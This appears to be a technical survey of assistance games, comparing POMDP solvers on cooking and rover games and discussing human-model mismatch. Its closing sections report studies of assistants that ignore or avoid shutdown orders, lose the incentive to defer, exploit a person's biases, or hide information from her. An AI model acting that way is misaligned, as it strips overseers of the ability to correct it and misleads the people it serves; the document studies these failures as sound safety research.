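Suppose a person wants tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1. She can stay silent or ring a bell, and then the assistant makes one drink. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. Ringing subtracts 0.1 from that value if she wants tea and 0.3 if she wants coffee. The best convention is to ring only for coffee, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

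Now suppose the search has settled on a convention in which the assistant always makes tea, which is worth only 0.90. A simulated human who wants coffee gets 0 if she stays silent and −0.3 if she rings. One who wants tea gets 1 if she stays silent and 0.9 if she rings. Both therefore usually stay silent, but the exploration bonus makes them ring occasionally. UCB1 tries a worse action about c² log N / Δ² times, where Δ is the difference in value, so in the long run the human who wants tea rings (0.3 / 0.1)² = 9 times as often as the one who wants coffee. The assistant finds that 90% of the rings come from people who want tea, so it keeps making tea.

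In this example, the search tries every action infinitely often, and every value estimate can be correct given how the other player behaves. The conditions in the first step of the proof hold, yet the result is not optimal. The example doesn't show how often a search would settle into such a convention, or that random variation would never get it out. But the short proof doesn't rule out a search staying stuck there, so it doesn't establish the theorem as stated.

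Exact value iteration with the modified update avoids the trap because it evaluates complete plans, such as "make coffee if she rings, and tea otherwise". The solver calculates that a coffee drinker would ring under this plan, gives the plan a value of 0.97 and chooses it over always making tea. In the tree search, the simulated human responds to a running average of everything the assistant has tried so far. She has no reason to ring until the assistant makes coffee often enough in response to a ring, and the assistant has no reason to make coffee until enough of the rings come from people who want it.

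A designer could run several searches from different random seeds and compare their values at the root. If one search returns 0.97 and another returns 0.90, the first has found a better plan than the second. This comparison would not help the designer choose between equally good conventions, and nothing in the search determines which one a real person will use.

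## Which solver suits which assistance game?

Exact value iteration avoids the poor conventions that can trap a tree search, but it can handle only very small games. Malik and colleagues measured the limits in 2018 by running exact value iteration, PBVI and POMCP on kitchen games of different sizes. They tested a standard version of each solver, which solves the coordinator's POMDP with all its decision rules, and an adapted version, which calculates the human's response instead.

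### Exact value iteration

The first experiment used two ingredients and two to six recipes. The table gives the time each version took and the number of two-step plans it would have to consider without pruning.

| Recipes | Standard: time | Standard: plans | Adapted: time | Adapted: plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 531,441 | 0.07 s | 81 |
| 3 | 395 s | 43 million | 0.11 s | 81 |
| 4 | out of memory | 3.5 billion | 0.16 s | 81 |
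| 5 | out of memory | 282 billion | 0.22 s | 81 |
| 6 | out of memory | 23 trillion | 0.31 s | 81 |

Each player can add either ingredient or wait. The coordinator chooses one action for the assistant and one for the human under each of the two recipes, so it has 3 × 3² = 27 actions. A two-step plan specifies a first action, then a second action for each of the human's three possible actions, which gives 27 × 27³ = 531,441 plans. The adapted solver chooses only the assistant's actions, so it has 3 × 3³ = 81 plans.

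Adding a third recipe multiplies the standard solver's plan count by 81, and the solver's running time rose by a factor of 89. With four recipes, storing a single eight-byte number for every plan would take 28 GB, more than the computer's 16 GB. Both solvers prune, so the plan counts are only a rough guide, but they predict fairly well where the standard solver fails.

In the adapted solver, adding a recipe only lengthens each alpha-vector. Going from two recipes to six triples the length of the vectors, and the running time rose about fourfold.

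A third ingredient is much harder for the solvers to handle. With three ingredients, the standard solver had not finished after two hours. The adapted solver took five seconds, at least 16 times as long as it needed for any game with two ingredients. With two recipes, the third ingredient raises the number of plans to about 1.07 billion for the standard solver and 1,024 for the adapted one.

The adapted solver slows down because every extra ingredient gives the human another action, and each plan must include a response to it. With n ingredients there are (n + 1)ⁿ⁺² two-step plans, which is 15,625 for four ingredients and 5.8 million for six.

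A longer game also increases the number of plans. With three ingredients and three rounds, the adapted solver would have to consider 4 × 1,024⁴, or about 4.4 trillion, plans before pruning.

### Point-based solvers

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues gave both versions of PBVI an hour and compared the values they reached. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum of 0.9025. A meal certain to be ready after two rounds would be worth this much with a discount factor of 0.95 (0.95² = 0.9025).

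With five ingredients, standard PBVI reached a value of 0, which means it found no plan that ever produced the right meal. The adapted version still reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. It handled far more human actions than exact value iteration because it builds plans only for selected beliefs.

Both versions did worse with more recipes. With four, standard PBVI reached 0.45125 and the adapted version 0.67875. The first figure is exactly half of 0.9025 and the second is almost exactly three quarters, so the solvers probably found plans that work for two and three of the four recipes, respectively. The adapted solver may have run out of time, or there may be no plan that works for all four.

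### Tree search

In the third experiment, each tree search ran 30,000 simulations. With two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly once there were more than four ingredients, and with six or seven only the adapted version solved the game. Malik and colleagues also ran the searches for 500,000 simulations on the six-ingredient game, and the adapted version approached the true value fastest.

POMCP may have begun to fail at five ingredients because there were too many pairs of consecutive actions to try. With four ingredients and two recipes, the coordinator has 125 actions and therefore 15,625 pairs, so 30,000 simulations are enough to try each pair. With five ingredients there are 46,656 pairs, which is more than the search can try. The adapted search compares only six assistant actions at each node.

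The experiment also included FV-POMCP (factored-value POMCP), which Amato and Oliehoek designed for teams that share all their observations and follow one central plan. In such a team, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of members. FV-POMCP avoids a separate average for every joint action by approximating the value as a sum,

Q(a) ≈ Σₑ Qₑ(aₑ),

where each e is a small group of team members and aₑ is what that group does. In one of their examples, agents fight fires in a row of houses, and the reward from each house depends only on the agents near it. The search keeps averages for each small group and finds the joint action with the highest total.

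With four ingredients and four recipes, the average values were:

| | Value after 30,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Standard POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |

The theory predicts this order, since the coordinator has 3,125 actions here and standard POMCP can try each one fewer than ten times at the root. But the ranges overlap a lot, so these three numbers alone are weak evidence. The failures of the standard versions in larger kitchens are more convincing.

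FV-POMCP's approximation also suits cooking less well than firefighting. Suppose a meal still needs one unit of bread and one of tomatoes, and each player will add one ingredient, so they succeed only if they choose different ones. If the search keeps separate averages for the human and the assistant, and both players try the ingredients equally often, every ingredient will appear to succeed half the time. Adding the two players' averages then gives all four combinations the same total, although two always succeed and two always fail. Keeping an average for each combination would show the difference, but in a two-player game these combinations are the joint actions that FV-POMCP was meant to avoid.

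Amato and Oliehoek expect good results only when the value is close to a sum of this kind. They show that even then, the estimates converge to the true values plus a bias that depends on how the search picks its actions. FV-POMCP can also run short of particles. In *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023) combined it with weighted particles, which raised the size of the firefighting teams it could handle from 10 agents to 64. Their methods were competitive with existing planners for small teams and better for large ones, but an assistance game with one human and one assistant has only two agents.

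### The rover game

Malik and colleagues repeated the tree-search experiment on a cooperative version of RockSample. A rover on a five-by-five grid can reach four rocks of different types. The human knows how much each type is worth, but the rover doesn't. In each turn, the rover moves by itself for up to a set number of steps, and then the human steers it for a set number of steps. The rover has to infer from where she drives it which rocks she values.

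A whole sequence of steps counts as one action, so the number of actions rises quickly. The rover has five actions, including waiting, when it can take one step at a time, and 13 when it can take two. Once the rover could take more than one step, standard POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately on a computer with 16 GB. The adapted search handled two steps for each player within two hours.

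Memory runs out because the coordinator has so many possible actions. If the human steers for two steps, she has 4² = 16 possible routes. With only three possible sets of rock values, the coordinator would have 16³ × 13 = 53,248 actions. POMCP stores a count and an average for every action at each node it adds, so a tree with 30,000 nodes would need about 1.6 billion such pairs.

Malik and colleagues report that the adapted tree search found the optimal policy. Tree search alone can't prove that a policy is optimal, and the experiment had no exact or point-based solution for comparison. They tried only tree search on this game because it handles large problems best.

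### What the experiments do not compare

These results show that the adaptation helps each solver, but not which solver is best. Exact value iteration ran until it finished or failed, PBVI had an hour, and POMCP had a fixed number of simulations. In the tests with four recipes, adapted PBVI reached 0.67875 and adapted POMCP reached 0.631, but an hour of PBVI may involve much more computation than 30,000 POMCP simulations, and the games may have had different numbers of ingredients.

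No later study appears to run all three kinds of solver on the same assistance game. The closest evidence comes from ordinary POMDPs. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, SARSOP beat POMCP on all four problems that SARSOP could solve. For example, it scored 21.56 against POMCP's 18.10 on the middle-sized RockSample. SARSOP failed on the other three problems because they had too many states or observations. POMCP had only one second per move, while SARSOP had planned in advance.

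*Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (2023) compared point-based solvers with a learned policy on a problem where gathering information is essential. An agent has to find the source of a smell from occasional whiffs. The learned policy did better in three of four cases, but training it took a lot of computation. The paper recommends SARSOP when solving time is limited. It also notes that point-based solvers need a discount factor strictly below 1, which may be inconvenient for an assistant whose task ends when the job is done.

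### The trade-offs

The table compares the solvers for cases where they don't have to search over decision rules, either because the human model is fixed or because the solver calculates the human's response.

| | Exact value iteration | Point-based methods | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | All probabilities and rewards | The same, plus a starting belief | A simulator that includes the human |
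| More world states | Longer vectors | Longer vectors | Little direct effect |
| More assistant actions | Many more plans | More work per backup | Fewer simulations per action |
| More human actions (observations) | Exponentially more plans | Moderate growth if the human model is fixed, possibly exponential if she responds | Fewer simulations per branch |
| More goals | Longer vectors | Longer vectors and more beliefs to cover | Fewer simulations per goal |
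| Guarantee | Optimal for a fixed or perfectly rational human | A loose error bound, or a measured gap with SARSOP | At best, convergence in the limit |
| Same result every time | Yes, apart from ties | Nearly, if the sampled beliefs are similar | Only with the same random seed and number of simulations |
| Time per decision | Very short | Short | A new search for every move |
| Reuse of the policy | From any starting belief | From beliefs near those it covered | Only the part of the tree below the latest move |

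With a fixed human model, a designer can use SARSOP unchanged and get its upper and lower bounds. Malik and colleagues did not test SARSOP with a human who responds to the assistant's plan.

Malik and colleagues ran a small study in which people cooked with a virtual robot. They originally wanted to vary the number of rounds, but they could solve the longer games only with POMCP, which did not guarantee that its plans were optimal or equally good from one run to the next. A difference between two robots might then have come from the quality of the search, so they kept every game to two rounds.

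For an assistant in everyday use, time per decision may matter more than repeatability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that planning over beliefs is too slow to do while a person waits, even with Malik and colleagues' exponential speedup. A point-based solver avoids this delay if it can finish computing beforehand.

No solver can be both fast and close to optimal in every assistance game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly, and gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would earn. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

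### How solver error affects asking

If a solver plans the steps after a question badly, it will undervalue the answer, and the assistant will ask too little.

Suppose a person wants one of 50 files, all equally likely. Opening a file ends the game and gives the assistant a reward of 1 if it is the right file and 0 otherwise. The assistant can first ask which file she wants, which subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Opening a file without asking earns 0.02 on average and asking first earns 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

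A tree search with random rollouts initially reaches the opposite conclusion. After the simulated person answers, the rollout opens a file at random, so the answer has no effect. Asking then appears to be worth 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, which is less than opening a file immediately.

The search can correct this only by learning which file to open after each answer. Trying every file once after every answer takes at least 50 × 50 = 2,500 simulations that begin with the question. If a search divides 30,000 simulations evenly among the 51 first actions, about 588 begin with the question, or about 12 for each answer. UCB1 will use nearly all of these on files it hasn't tried yet, so the estimated value of asking will stay close to −0.08. A search that explores less may do even worse, because it will rarely try the question when asking looks like the worst option.

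A better rollout policy solves this problem. If the rollout opens the file the person named, the first simulation of asking returns 0.9. The simulation is fair because the policy uses only the person's answer, which the real assistant would also hear.

PBVI can make the same mistake for a different reason. If its set of beliefs contains only the starting belief, it keeps a plan for opening just one file and uses that plan whatever the answer is. Once it has plans for k files, it values asking at k/50 − 0.1, which exceeds 0.02 when k is at least 7. PBVI will therefore choose to ask long before it has covered all 50 answers. As in Tiger, though, a small set may miss useful beliefs several steps away.

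An assistant using QMDP would never ask here if waiting carried no penalty, because QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal after its next action. According to *MPOGames* (2022), QMDP works well when actions have little effect on uncertainty, and point-based methods are more accurate. QMDP is therefore a poor match for an assistant that can ask questions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes a similar assumption about the human's next action and notes that this assumption is generally optimistic and rarely exact.

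Sampling error can also stop an assistant from seeking approval even when asking is the better choice. In the earlier example, an action might be worth +10 or −10 to a person. If she judges wrongly 30% of the time, proposing the action is worth 3 on average, while acting without asking is worth 2.

A planner that simulated each option 50 times would rank them in the wrong order about 28% of the time, because individual outcomes vary so much. With 560 simulations of each, the error rate falls to about 2%. The human and her goal are the same in both cases, so whether the assistant defers to her depends partly on how much computation it has.

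Errors can also make an assistant ask too many questions, as Macindoe's one-step sidekick did. A planner that treats a careless answer as certain will overvalue a single question. But when the search is too short or the rollouts ignore what the assistant has learned, the assistant usually asks too few.

### Choosing a solver

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Decide whether the human model can be fixed. If it can, use ordinary POMDP solvers. If the human's behaviour should depend on the assistant's plan, use the adapted versions.
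2. Check whether one action by the human is enough to reveal her goal.
3. Count the plans. If the solver can store all the plans it needs, with their alpha-vectors, use exact value iteration.
4. If there are too many plans but the states still fit in memory, use a point-based method. Choose SARSOP if the human model is fixed and a measured error is important.
5. If the states don't fit, use tree search. Keep an exact belief over the goals if they can be listed, and write rollouts that make use of the human's answers and actions.
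6. If there are too many goals to list or too many actions to try, use tree search with learned estimates.
7. Solve a smaller version of the game exactly, and compare how often the chosen solver asks or waits with how often the exact solution does.

For step 2, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* provides a quick test for games in which the human moves first in each round. The test first computes how an assistant would respond to a human who ignores it. It then finds the human's best actions for each goal, given that response. The game passes if no action is best for two different goals and if signalling the goal doesn't reduce the players' reward below what they would get if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The computation is proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of goals.

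In the paper's example, two blocks are already stacked and each player adds one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human can place her block at the side if the target is the first shape and on top if it is the second. Either way, the assistant can finish the right shape, so the game passes the test and needs no further planning.

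For step 5, Ye and colleagues point out that the rollouts can use a policy computed offline, so a designer could first solve a simplified game with a point-based method.

A kitchen with three ingredients, four recipes and two rounds is an example of a small game. In this example, the human responds to the assistant's plan, so step 1 calls for an adapted solver. The players move at the same time, so the quick test in step 2 doesn't apply without changes. For step 3, there are 1,024 two-step plans before pruning. The players can add at most four units of food, which gives 35 combinations of ingredients, so each alpha-vector has 35 × 4 = 140 entries. All the vectors take about a megabyte in total, so exact value iteration is the obvious choice.

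With six ingredients, the same calculation gives 5.8 million plans with 840 entries each, or about 39 GB. That is too much for the computer used in 2018, so adapted PBVI becomes the better option.

In the large game, which comes from *AssistanceZero*, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person knows what the house should look like. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and each player has more than 20,000 actions, although usually only a small number are valid at any moment.

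The paper fixes the human model, so the game is an assistance POMDP. The exact and point-based methods in steps 3 and 4 won't work because a single alpha-vector would need an entry for every possible house. The assistant also can't store an exact belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, and a set of particles would almost certainly not include the right house. The many possible actions would also slow ordinary POMCP. This leads to step 6, which uses neural networks to suggest which actions to try and to predict what the person is building.

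## What if the human does not act as the planner assumes?

Running a tree search for longer gives a more precise estimate of how well a plan works with the simulated human, but it can't show that the real human behaves differently. In the three-recipe kitchen, the assistant's best plan always succeeds with a human who starts with tomatoes when she wants soup. With a human who picks at random among the missing ingredients, the same plan succeeds five times in six. A search that assumes the first kind of human will estimate the plan's value at close to 1 in both cases.

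A wrong model of the human also distorts what the assistant learns. Suppose that in a longer cooking game the assistant assumes that people who want soup pause on 5% of their turns, and people who want a sandwich on 50%. Each pause then multiplies the odds that the person wants a sandwich by 10, and each turn without a pause multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If a hesitant person who wants soup pauses on four turns out of ten, the odds of a sandwich rise by a factor of about 213, and an assistant that began at 50/50 becomes 99.5% sure of the wrong dish. More particles would not have helped, because the assistant applied Bayes' rule correctly and the error came from the pause rates it assumed.

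### Humans who teach and humans who don't

Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the human doesn't match the assistant's model of her. They first compared two teams in kitchens with three ingredients. One team followed the joint solution, in which the human signals her recipe and the assistant expects her to. In the other, the human acted as if she were cooking alone and the assistant planned a best response to that, which amounts to using IRL. The first team always made the right recipe, while the second failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes. But both players differed between the teams, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the human's teaching from that of the assistant's expectations.

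A second experiment, with four recipes, does separate them. It paired four kinds of human with four assistants, each trained for one of those kinds. The table gives the share of games in which each pair made the right recipe.

| Actual human | Assistant expects: rational teacher | Boltzmann-rational teacher | Rational non-teacher | Boltzmann-rational non-teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
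| Rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Boltzmann-rational teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Rational non-teacher | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann-rational non-teacher | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the assistant's model of it. Averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.94 across humans but only from 0.66 to 0.77 across assistants. An assistant trained for a rational human who doesn't teach still succeeded every time with one who taught. Most of the joint solution's advantage in this kitchen therefore came from the human, whose behaviour the designer doesn't control.

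Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In theory, the assistant trained for a given human should do at least as well with her as any other assistant. But with the rational non-teacher, the assistant trained for her scored 0.698, and the one that expected a rational teacher scored 0.743. If each figure came from 100 games, its standard error would be about 0.045, as large as the gap.

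Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 kinds of human. These included some who occasionally acted at random and some with a bias towards waiting, modelled as an extra reward of 0.25 each time they waited. Teams again did much better when the human taught, and the human's other flaws did less harm in those teams.

Designers who don't know whether people will try to teach a robot can ask which wrong assumption is worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal human, who just pursues her goal, with a pedagogic one, who acts so as to teach a robot that takes her behaviour literally. It proves that a robot always does worse if it assumes a literal human is teaching than if it takes a pedagogic human literally.

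The definitions suggest that, with a literal human, a robot that correctly assumes she is literal does at least as well as one that reads lessons into her actions. If she then starts to teach the literal robot, the result can't get worse, because she chooses her actions to suit that robot. The kitchen results fit this pattern. The success rate was 1.00 when a rational teacher worked with an assistant that expected no teaching, and 0.74 when a literal human worked with an assistant that expected teaching. It is therefore safer to assume wrongly that people don't teach than to assume wrongly that they do.

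### A pilot study with twelve people

The simulated teachers computed their signals exactly, which real people can't do. Malik and colleagues therefore ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. One robot used the joint solution and the other used IRL. Each person played four games with each robot, one each for two, three, four and five possible recipes. Every game had three ingredients and two rounds, and the person saw the robot's move before choosing her own.

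Across all the games, people succeeded somewhat more often with the robot that expected teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). The advantage depended on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). With five recipes, the robot that expected teaching was clearly better, and with fewer, the two robots did about equally well. The result for five recipes comes from only 12 games per robot.

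Ten of the 12 participants also preferred the robot that expected teaching. Nine found it easier to work with, and it received higher ratings for fluency, trust and capability. However, the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching. This helped people play well with each robot, but the labels may also have influenced the ratings. The study also can't show whether people would teach a robot without being told that it expects them to.

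Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One said she had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with both. If that is typical, people may teach by habit, and a robot that expects teaching could benefit without any instructions. But ten of the participants had a technical background, all were between 18 and 25, and two-round games make teaching easy.

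Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" in the main text, which fits the data better than their claim in the appendix that it provides "strong evidence" that CIRL works better than IRL in practice.

### Adding a person's biases to the belief

An assistant can also treat the person's biases as something to learn. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski consider someone who faces a new problem, can't state her reward function and has biases she may not know about. The assistant suggests an action at each step, but she makes the decision. Its belief covers both her goal θ and her biases, written φ here, and it updates this belief after each of her actions:

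b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) π_H(a_H | x, advice; θ, φ).

The human model has two stages. She first picks an action of her own, usually a good one by her own estimate. She then compares it with the advice and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much better she thinks the suggested action is. With β = 1, she accepts advice that seems better by 1 about 73% of the time and advice that seems worse by 1 about 27% of the time. Her biases affect her estimates of the values, so she may reject good advice.

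The planner is a variant of MCTS that uses root sampling, as POMCP does. Each simulation draws one goal and one set of biases from the belief, keeps both fixed, and uses the sampled goal to calculate rewards. The averages in the tree therefore include the benefit of advice that reveals what kind of person the assistant is helping. The assistant learns nothing about the person from her response to a suggestion if every kind of person would react to it in the same way.

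De Peuter and Kaski first tested the method on planning a day trip. Each simulated person had 12 hours and chose from 100 sights according to her interests and her tolerance for admission prices. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a person refused a museum, an assistant that didn't know about the bias might conclude that she disliked museums. An assistant that knew about it could suggest a stop on the way to the museum first, and the museum later.

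Over 75 runs, the trips planned with advice were significantly better than those from every competing method once the person had taken 18 actions. The competing methods included assistants that first learned her preferences, by watching her or asking her to compare trips, and then took over the planning. An assistant that could both give advice and change the trip directly was ahead after eight interactions. After 11 interactions, two versions that assumed either that everyone had the anchoring bias or that nobody did were significantly worse than the version that inferred whether the person had it, so the gain did not come from advice alone.

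In the second test, the person managed stocks of three products for 50 steps and consistently overestimated or underestimated demand. The table gives the average reward over 20 runs.

| Type of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Sharing control, with the assistant acting by default | 163.1 |
| Watching the person, then taking over | 165.6 |
| Advice and direct action | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
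| Taking over with the true reward function known | 187.6 |

Advice alone did nearly as well as knowing the true reward function, but it required the person to make all 50 decisions. When she made only a few, the assistant did better by taking over from the start, using only its prior.

In both tests, the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the assistant used for planning. De Peuter and Kaski tested an imperfect set of possible reward functions, but they acknowledge that they did not test a wrong human model. The designer must list the possible biases, so a bias missing from the list can still mislead the assistant.

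Even a complete list may not be enough, because behaviour does not always reveal goals and biases separately, a result De Peuter and Kaski cite from Armstrong and Mindermann. A tourist who never adds distant sights may be anchored to her route, or she may dislike walking. If both explanations predict the same response to every suggestion, the planner cannot tell them apart, however many responses it observes.

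Giving advice limits the damage from such errors, because the person can reject a bad suggestion. This protection is weaker if her biases make her accept bad suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken her control.

### Teaching in one round

Assuming that people don't teach is safer on average, but it can leave a person unable to correct the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with the block-building game from the previous section. The "wide" target has both new blocks at the side, and the "tall" target has one at the side and another on top. Someone who ignores the robot has to place her block at the side if she wants the wide shape, but can place it in either position if she wants the tall one.

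Suppose the robot expects such a person and gives the wide shape a prior probability of b. After it sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, whatever she does. The paper calls this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling.

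The remedy is to calculate how a person would teach this robot and to interpret her actions accordingly. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The calculation assumes that the robot makes occasional mistakes, choosing its responses with Boltzmann probabilities. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the robot, her two options have these values:

| Target | Block at the side | Block on top |
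|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The best action is now different for each target. A robot that expects a perfectly rational teacher can therefore conclude that a block at the side means wide and a block on top means tall. This inference depends on the assumed mistakes, because if the robot always took its best action, the two options would tie in both rows and neither would identify the target.

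The paper proves that this reasoning solves the whole game if the game passes the quick test in the previous section. Once the human has acted, the robot knows her goal, and the team can earn as much as if the robot had known it from the beginning, which is the most any pair of strategies can earn. The planner therefore only has to solve the fully observed problem for each goal and compare actions for a single step, without planning over beliefs.

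The paper calls this robot corrigible because the person can get either shape as long as the robot's prior rules out neither. The word usually has a broader meaning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Soares and colleagues' definition, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", including being shut down or having its goals changed. The theorem covers only a person's ability to choose among goals the robot already considers possible.

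The proof also assumes perfect rationality in the limit. The robot could instead expect a Boltzmann-rational teacher. With the values in the table, a block at the side would then raise its belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71 if her β is 5, but only to 0.31 if her β is 1. When β is 1, the robot still builds the tall shape.

If the person doesn't teach, the robot that expects teaching can do worse than the one that doesn't. With b = 0.2, the robot that expects no teaching always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is always right when the person teaches. When the person doesn't, it still builds the wide shape for everyone who wants it, but it also builds it for half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 60% of the time. On average, it does better than the other robot only if more than half of the people it works with teach.

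*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* responds that a robot is more responsive and gives people more control when it expects them to teach it, whether or not the model is accurate. In this example, people who want the wide shape gain a way to get it, but people who want the tall shape have to know the convention. The paper tested its method only in simulated block-building, so it doesn't establish how quickly people would learn such a convention.

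### When the assistant has no reason to accept correction

An assistant that is uncertain about the goal has a reason to defer to the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove that reason. In its example, a safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, and the two values are equally likely. The human knows θ and recommends an action.

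The assistant's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns 2 − 52θ into 2 + 52θ. With this error, the risky action's computed reward is either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the assistant takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and these contribute −2.5 to the average. Even with perfect play in all other games, the average is −1.05.

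Carey then adds a shutdown option, worth 0 to the human, and several ways of making the assistant use it:

| Version of the game | Faulty assistant's response | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human can recommend shutdown | Ignores her | Negative |
| The program forces the assistant to obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | 1.45 |
| The same, but the assistant can avoid the state where the order applies | Avoids that state | Negative |
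| The assistant also earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working assistant | 0 |
| The reward for shutting down equals what the assistant would otherwise expect, and avoiding the order has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but avoiding the order brings a small gain | Avoids that state | Negative |

The human averages 1.45 by recommending the risky action if θ = 0, and otherwise recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the assistant ignores her. She earns 2 when θ = 0 and an average of 0.9 otherwise. Carey describes a simpler strategy that averages 0.9, in which the human recommends the safe action and then shutdown, whatever θ is.

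Earlier theorems supporting deference don't apply to these games because they assume that the assistant has the correct belief about θ. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. A designer might try to prevent it by making the assistant uncertain about everything that could matter, but Carey argues that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Any practical shortcut could introduce its own errors.

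Another proposal has the assistant obey the human for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicts the human's actions badly. Carey describes a case in which this check fails. The assistant mistakes two different actions for one, so whichever one the human chooses matches its prediction, and it concludes that its predictions are perfect. Once the trial ends, it always takes the worse of the two, so if the better one is shutting down, it never shuts down.

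He recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program is wrong, and an assistant that has no incentive to disable it. He thinks the CIRL framework could describe such a system but doesn't construct one. His games prove that these failures are possible but don't measure how common they are, since he chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 for illustration.

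A different objection applies even if the program has no bugs. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. The institute objects that an assistant has no reason to defer once it has learned all it expects to learn. In the post's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might ask people about colours, but it would have no reason to ask whether they wanted paperclips.

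In the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −10, deferring is better only if the human makes mistakes less often than the assistant expects to make them itself.

One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way, because if its confidence is justified, it serves the person better by acting alone than by letting her block good actions by mistake. But its confidence may not be justified: the assistant that misread a hesitant person's pauses was 99.5% sure of the wrong dish, and by its own calculation it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

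Another partial solution is for the robot to expect people to teach. In the block game, a signal from a perfectly rational teacher overrides any prior short of certainty. With realistic noise, however, a confident robot is again hard to correct. If the robot starts with a 0.1% belief that the human wants the wide shape, and β is 5 for the human and 1 for the robot, a block placed at the side raises that belief only to about 0.18%. The robot is already almost sure that she wants the tall shape, so it expects that someone who did want it would do almost equally well wherever she put the block, and it learns little from her choice.

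### When the human can't see everything either

So far we have assumed that the human knows her goal and sees the whole visible state. Malik and colleagues' modified update depends on this, because it finds her best action by looking up the alpha-vector entries for the actual state. If she can't see the state, she has to average over the states she thinks are possible. Her belief depends on her own past observations, which the assistant may not know, so the update no longer applies.

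In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which each player may have private observations. These games are as hard as general Dec-POMDPs. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide information from her. They call an action observation-interfering if another action has the same effects and rewards but gives her strictly more information.

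An assistant may interfere with what a person observes to communicate with her. Suppose she has to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list she sees. Each removal hides a fact, but if she knows the policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant never needs to interfere like this if it has no private information or can communicate freely. They add that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

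An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone wants. If a person is choosing between two general-purpose computers, her choice doesn't show whether she would prefer one designed for graphics. If the assistant falsely labels one of them as a graphics machine, her choice reveals her preference, and the assistant can use it in later decisions. She could instead signal her preference by which of the two real options she picks, but this would require an agreed code and might mean picking the computer she likes less. If she and the assistant can communicate freely, the assistant no longer has this incentive to interfere.

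The remaining incentive to hide information comes from the human model. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. She can learn which setting is better and by how much from a full manual, or only which is better from a short summary. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4, so she chooses it 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses it 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, which averages only 3.86, so the assistant hides the manual.

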